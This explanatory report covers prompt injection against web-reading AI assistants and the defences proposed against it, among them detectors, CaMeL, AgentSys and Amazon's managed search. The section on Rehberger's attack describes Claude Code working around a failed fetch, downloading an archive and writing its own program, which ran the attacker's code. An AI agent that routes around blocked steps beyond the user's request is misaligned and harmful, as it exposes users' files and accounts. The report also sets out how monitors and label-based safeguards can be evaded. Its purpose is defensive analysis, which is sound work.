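Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 models and found that even the most capable, including models that reason at length, had trouble with hostile pages. Detectors trained on simpler attacks were likely to miss many of the realistic ones. Large reasoning models can do better, but they slow down browsing. The researchers' own detector did best, but it had an advantage because the same process generated its training and test pages. A real attacker wouldn't follow that process.

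False alarms are a bigger problem on the open web than in a test with many hostile pages. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed planted instructions on about one in 124,000 Common Crawl pages. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless pages would raise about 1,240 false alarms for every page with a planted instruction. If each alarm kept a page from the resident, the detector would disrupt the assistant more than attackers do.

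A developer can make a detector less sensitive, but then it misses more attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that many large models don't provide the scores needed to adjust this balance. A milder response to each alarm would help. For example, the application could let the model read a flagged page but stop it from sending anything until the user approves.

### Rehberger's attack on Claude Code

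*A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, in The Next Web, describes how Rehberger got past a detector and an action filter in an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Each step looked reasonable. The user asks for a summary of the attacker's page, but the fetch fails, as Saxton recounts. Claude works around the failure and downloads an archive. It refuses to run a program from the archive and writes its own to read the files. Rehberger had planned for that refusal, and Claude's program runs Rehberger's code.

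In the demonstration, the code only opened the computer's calculator, but it could have done anything the user's account allowed. Another version started a second Claude session with its own tools.

Rehberger tested three variants of the attack five times each, and each variant worked in three or four of its runs (60 to 80 percent). This shows that the attack is practical, but five runs per variant are too few to measure the success rate precisely. Rehberger calls the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

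Rehberger's attack weakens Anthropic's argument, made in its system card, that an attacker would have to defeat the probes and the action classifier independently. If each missed 10 percent of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only 1 percent would get past both. But Rehberger's method made both likely to miss for the same reason, because the page didn't have to command the model to do anything harmful and none of Claude's actions looked dangerous by itself. The attack doesn't contradict Anthropic's browser test, in which no attack on Opus 5 got past auto mode, since Rehberger used a different product and designed the attack for it.

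### Who is responsible

Anthropic told Rehberger that Claude Code was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company described auto mode as a convenience with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". There is a reasonable case for this position, because a classifier that judges actions will always miss some harmful ones and Anthropic doesn't control what else is on the user's computer. The user or their employer decides whether to run the agent next to private files and passwords or in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little to steal.

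Rehberger largely agrees about the remedy. He argues that the real security boundary is the operating system's isolation and control over network connections, and he advises people not to trust a model's output.

The case against Anthropic is that someone who asks for a summary has not knowingly agreed to let the model download an archive and write a program. Auto mode, which the system card calls Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, has been Claude Code's default since mid-August. Only Anthropic can change that default for everyone, and it has far more data than any user about how often the safeguards fail.

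The technical disagreement is therefore small. The harder issue is who should have to know that auto mode isn't a security boundary. A company that runs coding agents on its own servers can fairly be expected to isolate them, but that is a lot to ask of someone who installed the product, kept the default settings and wanted to know what a web page said. The design is flawed for that person, even if the product is "working as designed".

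### Whether training can make the rate low enough

The case for optimism is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, the rate fell from 6.04 percent for Fable 5 to 2.64 percent for Fable 5.1. In Gray Swan's test, the rate after 15 tries fell from 6.5 to 1.0 percent. According to The Decoder, the system card for Opus 5, which came out in July, reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If this continues, injection could become a rare nuisance that companies manage much as they manage card fraud.

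Sceptics answer that these rates hold only for the attacks in the test. When Opus 5 launched, its rate in Gray Swan's test was 2.0 percent after 15 tries. By September, Gray Swan had added newer attacks and scenarios, and the rate was 4.8 percent. New browser attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios when Opus 5 had no safeguards, although auto mode still stopped them all.

The coding tests showed the largest change. Gray Swan's older attacker succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts against Opus 5 without safeguards. The stronger attacker, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93 percent of attempts on the same 40 scenarios.

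Anthropic considers that second test far easier for the attacker than a real attack. The attacker had practised on the exact scenarios and got 200 tries at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the system and risks detection with every attempt. This objection is fair for a private system such as the council's assistant, but weaker for a product that anyone can install, because an attacker can practise on their own copy for as long as they like without alerting anyone. Attacks also carry over between models. Browser attacks built against Opus 4.7, for example, worked on its successors.

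OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and David C reached a similar conclusion because models mix instructions and data. Neither view rules out a very low rate of successful attacks, but training only gives a developer evidence about attacks that someone has already tried, so it can't guarantee that a model will resist new ones.

The acceptable rate of obedience depends on who is attacking and what the model can do. If the council's assistant reads 100,000 pages a year, meets planted instructions as rarely as Common Crawl's figures suggest and obeys 1 percent of them, it would obey one about every 124 years. But if an attacker gets the assistant to read a hostile page while answering each of 10,000 residents, the same rate means about 100 successes. A council might accept that if the worst outcome were a poor summary, but not if the assistant could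 take payments, unless a safeguard that didn't rely on the model's judgement protected them.

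## System designs that limit what a fetched page can do

Some researchers assume that a hostile page will eventually fool the model, so they use ordinary software to limit the harm that follows. Most of their designs keep fetched text away from the model that chooses the actions. Amazon's managed search tool doesn't do this, but it can answer questions without contacting any outside server.

### One model to plan and another to read

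In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the models.

Suppose the resident asks for a summary of the garden waste page. The planner instructs the controller to fetch the page and store it as $VAR1, then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the page to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and notifies the planner only that the summary is ready. The planner then instructs the controller to display $VAR2. The planner never receives the text of the page or the summary. If the page contains an instruction to email the resident's details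 to a stranger, only the quarantined model processes it, and that model can't send email.

The planner can safely receive an answer that the quarantined model picks from a fixed list, such as "fee page", "news" or "other", because the controller can check that the answer is on the list before passing it on. Free text is unsafe because the quarantined model may repeat the attacker's instructions in its own words. Claude Code's separate page-reading model therefore gives weaker protection, as its written answer goes back to the main model.

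Willison described the proposal as "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. The user also still sees the summary, so text from a hostile page could persuade them to paste private details into another site.

### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe another weakness of the split in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The planner writes the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then follow the plan as written and send the document to the attacker.

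CaMeL keeps the two models and also tracks where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

First, the planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. If the resident asked the council's assistant to email them this year's charge, the program might look like this:

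```
page  = fetch(garden_waste_page)
price = quarantined_model("Find this year's charge", page,
                          answer_type=number)
send_email(recipient=resident_address, text=price)
```

The planner finishes the program before the system fetches anything, so nothing on the page can add a line to it.

CaMeL's own interpreter then runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their labels, so "price" carries the labels of "page".

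Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a rule for that tool. A rule for email might allow only trusted recipients. The resident's address comes from their council account, so this email would go out. If the program had taken the address from the web page, the label would show that, and the interpreter would block the email or ask the resident to approve it.

Rules can also protect private data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule against emailing private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it. A developer could write a similar rule that made the fetch tool refuse any address that depended on the resident's details. In principle, this would cover more than Anthropic's address rule does. Paul's site leaked a name through Claude's choice of links. Under CaMeL, a link chosen by a model that had read the name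 would inherit the name's private label.

The split also has a privacy benefit. Extracting a price is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that provides the planner then never receives the contents of the user's files.

### How many tasks CaMeL completes

This protection leaves more tasks unfinished. Several research groups have measured this effect by rerunning CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office applications, with 629 attack cases. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, completed 63.5 percent of the ordinary tasks without protection and 30.0 percent with CaMeL. Attacks succeeded 30.7 percent of the time without protection and never with CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL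 completed 29 of the 97 tasks, or about 30 percent, and no attacks succeeded.

Some of that security comes from the agent stopping before it has much opportunity to do harm. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attack cases in which CaMeL stopped the attack but also left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before stopping. *MetaPermit* attributes much of this to the model it used, MiniMax-M2.7, which didn't reliably write programs that CaMeL could run.

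CaMeL reduces task completion less when the model is stronger. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Those tests used no rules on tool calls, so they measure only the loss in performance from fixing a plan in advance. Rules can reduce it much more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the rules halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

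### A hidden order and a false price

CaMeL protects the resident much better against a hidden instruction than against a false price. In the program above, the quarantined model must return the charge as a number. The true charge is £52, but an attacker has changed the page.

Suppose the attacker adds a hidden instruction to email the resident's details to an outsider. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it has no email tool, and the program has no step that sends email. If the model returns a sentence where the price should be, the interpreter rejects it because it isn't a number. The resident gets no answer, but their details stay private.

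Suppose the attacker changes the charge to £0. The quarantined model returns zero, which is a valid number, so the program runs as planned and the email goes to the right person. The resident is wrongly told that garden waste collection is free, even though nothing in the system has malfunctioned. An out-of-date page would mislead the resident in the same way, without any attack.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) separates the security of control flow from that of data flow. Control flow is which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is the movement of values into those actions. A plan written in advance secures the control flow. Labels and rules restrict where a value can go, but they can't establish that it is true. The label on the price records that it came from the council's page, and would be the same whether the page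 gave £52 or £0.

A false value does more damage when the program acts on it. Suppose the resident asks the assistant to sign them up if the charge is under £40. The program then contains one branch that signs them up and another that doesn't. A false price of zero selects the first, and the resident gets a bill for £52. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker can choose among the actions the planner has already written but can't add new ones.

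Related designs have the same limit. *PlanGuard* (2026) compares an agent's actions with those expected by a planner that never reads outside text. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that is in an email, the planner can confirm that a payment should occur but cannot check the amount.

Ordinary checks on the value help a little. The council could reject any charge below £20, which would catch the zero but not a false price of £42. Taking a payment amount from the council's own fee database is much safer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system that asks the user for a critical value before starting if neither the request nor an approved source can supply it. This works well for the email address of someone the user knows, but it wouldn't help the resident, who is asking because they don't know the charge.

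### Gaps in the separation

The guarantee depends on correct labels, and Garby and colleagues found two ways a leak can get past CaMeL's labels. The first can occur when a program skips a change. Suppose a program changes a variable only if the resident's account balance is low. When the balance is low, CaMeL labels the changed variable as private. When the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. A later step could send that value out without breaking a rule.

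The second leak comes from retries. When a rule blocks a program, the failure can reveal one bit about the private data that triggered the rule. CaMeL's labels don't cover the retry loop, so repeated attempts can reveal a secret one bit at a time.

These flaws are much harder to exploit than a fetch tool that opens any address. They still matter because CaMeL's main advantage over a detector is that it should protect against attacks nobody has tried, and Debenedetti and colleagues had not formally proved that it does. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and used the proof checker Lean to prove that it tracks data correctly. Their agent completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof covers only how the system tracks data, so a page could still be false and the developer's rules could still be poorly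 chosen.

These designs can also fail when several protected agents work together, because one agent's untrusted data can become part of another's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up one agent to read job applicants' details from a database, a coordinator to summarise them, and a third agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. Each agent was designed to keep untrusted text away from its own planner. The researchers then planted an instruction in the database. It didn't affect the first two agents' plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and added an email to an outsider.

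Their remedy gives each request between agents one field for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with the remedy. Nearly all the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without these protections, so the test is too easy to show how much CaMeL helps the best models.

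### AgentSys

Wen and colleagues designed AgentSys to restore some of the flexibility that CaMeL removes. Its main agent chooses a step, receives a short result and then chooses the next, rather than committing to a complete plan at the start.

A hostile page that stays in an agent's context window gives the attacker several chances, because in an ordinary agent the model reads the page again at every later step. In tests of unprotected agents on tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 61 percent of the time when the planted text arrived with the first result, 15 percent with the second and 6 percent with the third.

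In AgentSys, the main agent lists the fields it needs before each tool call, for example a field called "price" that contains a number. The system makes the call and gives the output to a temporary worker agent. The worker also receives the list of fields and a short record of the tool calls so far, but not the user's question or the earlier conversation. It extracts the requested values, and the main agent receives only those. The system then discards the worker along with the page.

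Unlike Willison's quarantined model, a worker can use tools. Before a worker does anything that could change the outside world, such as sending an email, a separate model checks whether the action fits the user's request. This model doesn't read the tool's output, so text on the page can't reach it directly. If it rejects the action, another model deletes any text that resembles an instruction and the worker starts again, up to a fixed number of times.

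The table shows results from Wen and colleagues for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo. The last column gives the total number of tokens each system used.

| Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |

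AgentSys completed about as many of the 97 ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent, with a difference of 0.8 percentage points, or less than one task. It used about four times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, while CaMeL used more than seven times as many. A council that pays by the token would notice the increase, though a short question about bins costs little to begin with.

Isolation prevented more attacks from succeeding than the two checking models did. Attacks succeeded 2.2 percent of the time with isolated workers and no checking models, and 8.6 percent of the time with the checking models and no isolation.

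This freedom weakens the guarantee, because AgentSys's main agent reads the returned values to choose its next step, while CaMeL's planner never reads them. A field meant for a person's name can hold a sentence addressed to the model. Wen and colleagues tested attacks that target this weakness, including some that a second model revised after each failure. The attack success rate rose to 2.1 percent overall and to 6.9 percent on the banking tasks.

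A number field should be safer, but only if code enforces the type. AgentSys checks that the worker's reply is valid JSON but treats the requested types as guidance for the worker, so a reply with a sentence in the price field could pass. A developer using this design for the council would benefit from adding a strict type check, which takes a few lines of code.

AgentSys checks a worker's actions only if they could change something, and a model decides which tools can do so and which only read. A fetch tool's requests can carry data out, but the model might class it as read-only because it looks as if it only reads. A misled worker might then open an attacker's address without a check. The worker doesn't have the conversation, so it would have little to reveal, but the record of earlier tool calls could include something private, such as the resident's postcode. This risk follows from the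 published design, and Wen and colleagues don't report testing it. The council could avoid it by classing every live fetch as an action that needs approval.

### Amazon's managed search

AWS instead limits the search and fetching steps by running them itself through a managed search service. One model still reads the results and chooses the actions. AWS launched the service in June 2026 for AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Developers previously had to connect an outside search company and build the surrounding software themselves, according to AWS's *Announcing Web Search on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore for Agentic Web Retrieval* (2026). In August, AWS offered a similar tool directly to models on Bedrock.

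The Bedrock tool has two operations. Search returns titles, addresses and snippets, always from Amazon's own index. Fetch returns the content of a particular page. Fetch used stored copies until 19 August, when AWS's *Launching External Web Access for Web Search on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that it could also retrieve live pages.

Live access requires a permission and a setting. An administrator grants the permission to the account or program making the request. The setting is on by default, and the developer controls it in each request. With both in place, fetch looks for a stored copy first and contacts the outside site only if it doesn't find a suitable one.

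With live access off, the tool removes two of the risks in the AWS sample. A hostile page can't make the tool send the resident's details to an attacker's server, because the tool sends no request outside AWS. The council also has no fetching code of its own, so it can't mishandle redirects or expose an execution role to theft through that code. Queries stay within AWS too, so a resident's name doesn't go to a separate search company.

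Turning on live access brings back the first risk. AWS's *Identity and access management for Web Search* explains that fetch accepts any address the model produces, including one it makes up, which is looser than Anthropic's address rule. AWS warns that this could leak data and advises customers with sensitive data to keep live access off. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turns it off in every search request it makes through Bedrock.

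Administrators also need to read the permissions carefully. AWS supplies two ready-made policies for live access, one with "ReadOnly" in its name and one with "FullAccess", but both currently grant the same permissions. Choosing the "ReadOnly" policy therefore does not prevent outside requests.

Hostile text is a risk with live access on or off, because the index can contain copies of hostile pages. AWS's guide to the tool doesn't describe screening the index for planted instructions. The council could get some of the benefit of Willison's split by having a model with no other tools run the search and return only a number.

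Answers can also still be out of date. AWS's *Introducing Web Search on Amazon Bedrock for foundation model grounding* describes the index as continually refreshed, but its copy of the council's page may still be old on the day the charge changes. Live access may not fix this, because fetch uses a stored copy when it can and the guide doesn't say how old that copy can be.

The default setting can cause a less obvious failure. AWS's standard full-access policy for Bedrock includes search and fetch but not live access. If the developer leaves the setting on without adding the extra permission, every fetch fails, even when Amazon has a stored copy of the page. The request still returns a success code, and the model may answer from snippets without mentioning the failed fetches. The answer can also cite a page the tool never opened. A developer can find the refused fetches in AWS's activity logs,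 but only after switching on detailed logging for the tool.

### When the page changes the task

Critics of designs like CaMeL object that useful work often depends on what a page contains. If the garden waste page links to a PDF of the new fees, an ordinary agent opens the PDF. A CaMeL program opens it only if the planner included a step for that case. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this limitation caused most of CaMeL's task failures.

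They also found programs that used the wrong data. When some agents couldn't find records for the requested machine or dates, they returned records for similar ones, and the program accepted these because it had no instruction to check. For the council, this could mean reporting last year's charge as this year's. A model that had read the page might have detected the wrong date.

*AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences on tasks that change as they unfold. GPT-4o completed far fewer of these tasks with each defence tested on it than with none, although most of those defences had performed well on AgentDojo, whose tasks are predictable. Benchmarks of predictable tasks therefore probably understate how much defences reduce task completion.

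Foerster and colleagues reply that tasks are more predictable than they look. They tested this on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, which seems close to the worst case for a plan written in advance. Their planner prepared for many possible screens, and its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57 percent of a leading model's unprotected performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, it kept 28 percent.

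They expect the loss to shrink as models get better at planning. The results from Peters-Gill and colleagues support this, though five models are too few to establish a trend. A loss of 13 points with the best models is still large for a general research assistant, which has to follow leads it can't predict. AgentSys suits that work better. The council's assistant answers a narrow range of questions about a website the council controls, so a developer could write most of the plans in advance and test them.

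### Asking the user to approve

When a rule can't settle whether an action is safe, the remaining option is to ask the user. Willison argued in 2023 that this would fail because people who use an assistant to avoid tedious work will soon click "OK" on everything. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge the same problem and call it user fatigue. The argument is plausible, but neither source offers data on how often users approve harmful actions.

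CaMeL reduces how often the resident has to approve an action. If the resident's own address is on the trusted list, an email to it goes out without a question, and the resident decides only about unfamiliar recipients. The labels could also make each question more useful, since the resident has a better chance of spotting a problem when asked "Send this to an address found on an outside website?" than when asked "Send email?"

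Foerster and colleagues point out that a complete plan also lets a user approve everything once, before the assistant has read any hostile text. But their plans for computer tasks averaged 213 lines of code, and even the AgentDojo plans averaged 52. Few residents would read a plan of either length, so the application would have to summarize it in a sentence or two. Users also can't approve a value that the assistant hasn't found yet, such as the amount of a bill.

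Google uses a second model for the checking in Chrome, where a Gemini-based agent can act on web pages. Google says that the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design. However, Chrome's main planning model reads the pages, so the check has to work even when a page may have already manipulated the planner. Fatigue doesn't affect a model's checks, but they can still be wrong, so this design provides no firm guarantee either.

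### Who writes the rules

Debenedetti and colleagues also concede that CaMeL needs people to write security rules and keep them up to date. Willison worries about any system that leaves this to ordinary users, and admits he hasn't fully mastered AWS's permissions after two decades in application security. Rules that are too loose let data out, while strict ones can block a lot of work, as the banking result from Garby and colleagues shows.

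For some agents, good rules may be nearly impossible to write. A rule about clicking is less clear than a rule about sending email, because the same click could close a window or confirm a purchase. Foerster and colleagues left such rules out of their tests for this reason. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL without rules, and the fixed plan alone stopped almost all the attacks. A developer can therefore start with the plan and add rules only for actions that could do serious harm.

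Willison hopes for well-chosen defaults, which would move the job from the user to the developer. That is realistic for a narrow service such as the council's, whose developer might need only four rules.

| Action | Condition | If the condition isn't met |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a page | The address is on the council's website and contains no private details | Refuse |
| Send an email | The recipient's address comes from the resident's account | Ask the resident |
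| Take a payment | The amount comes from the council's fee database | Refuse |
| Show an answer | Any links lead to the council's website | Remove the links |

With these rules, a false price of zero on a web page can't change what the resident pays. The false price can still appear in the answer, because the assistant has to repeat content from the page to tell the resident what it says.
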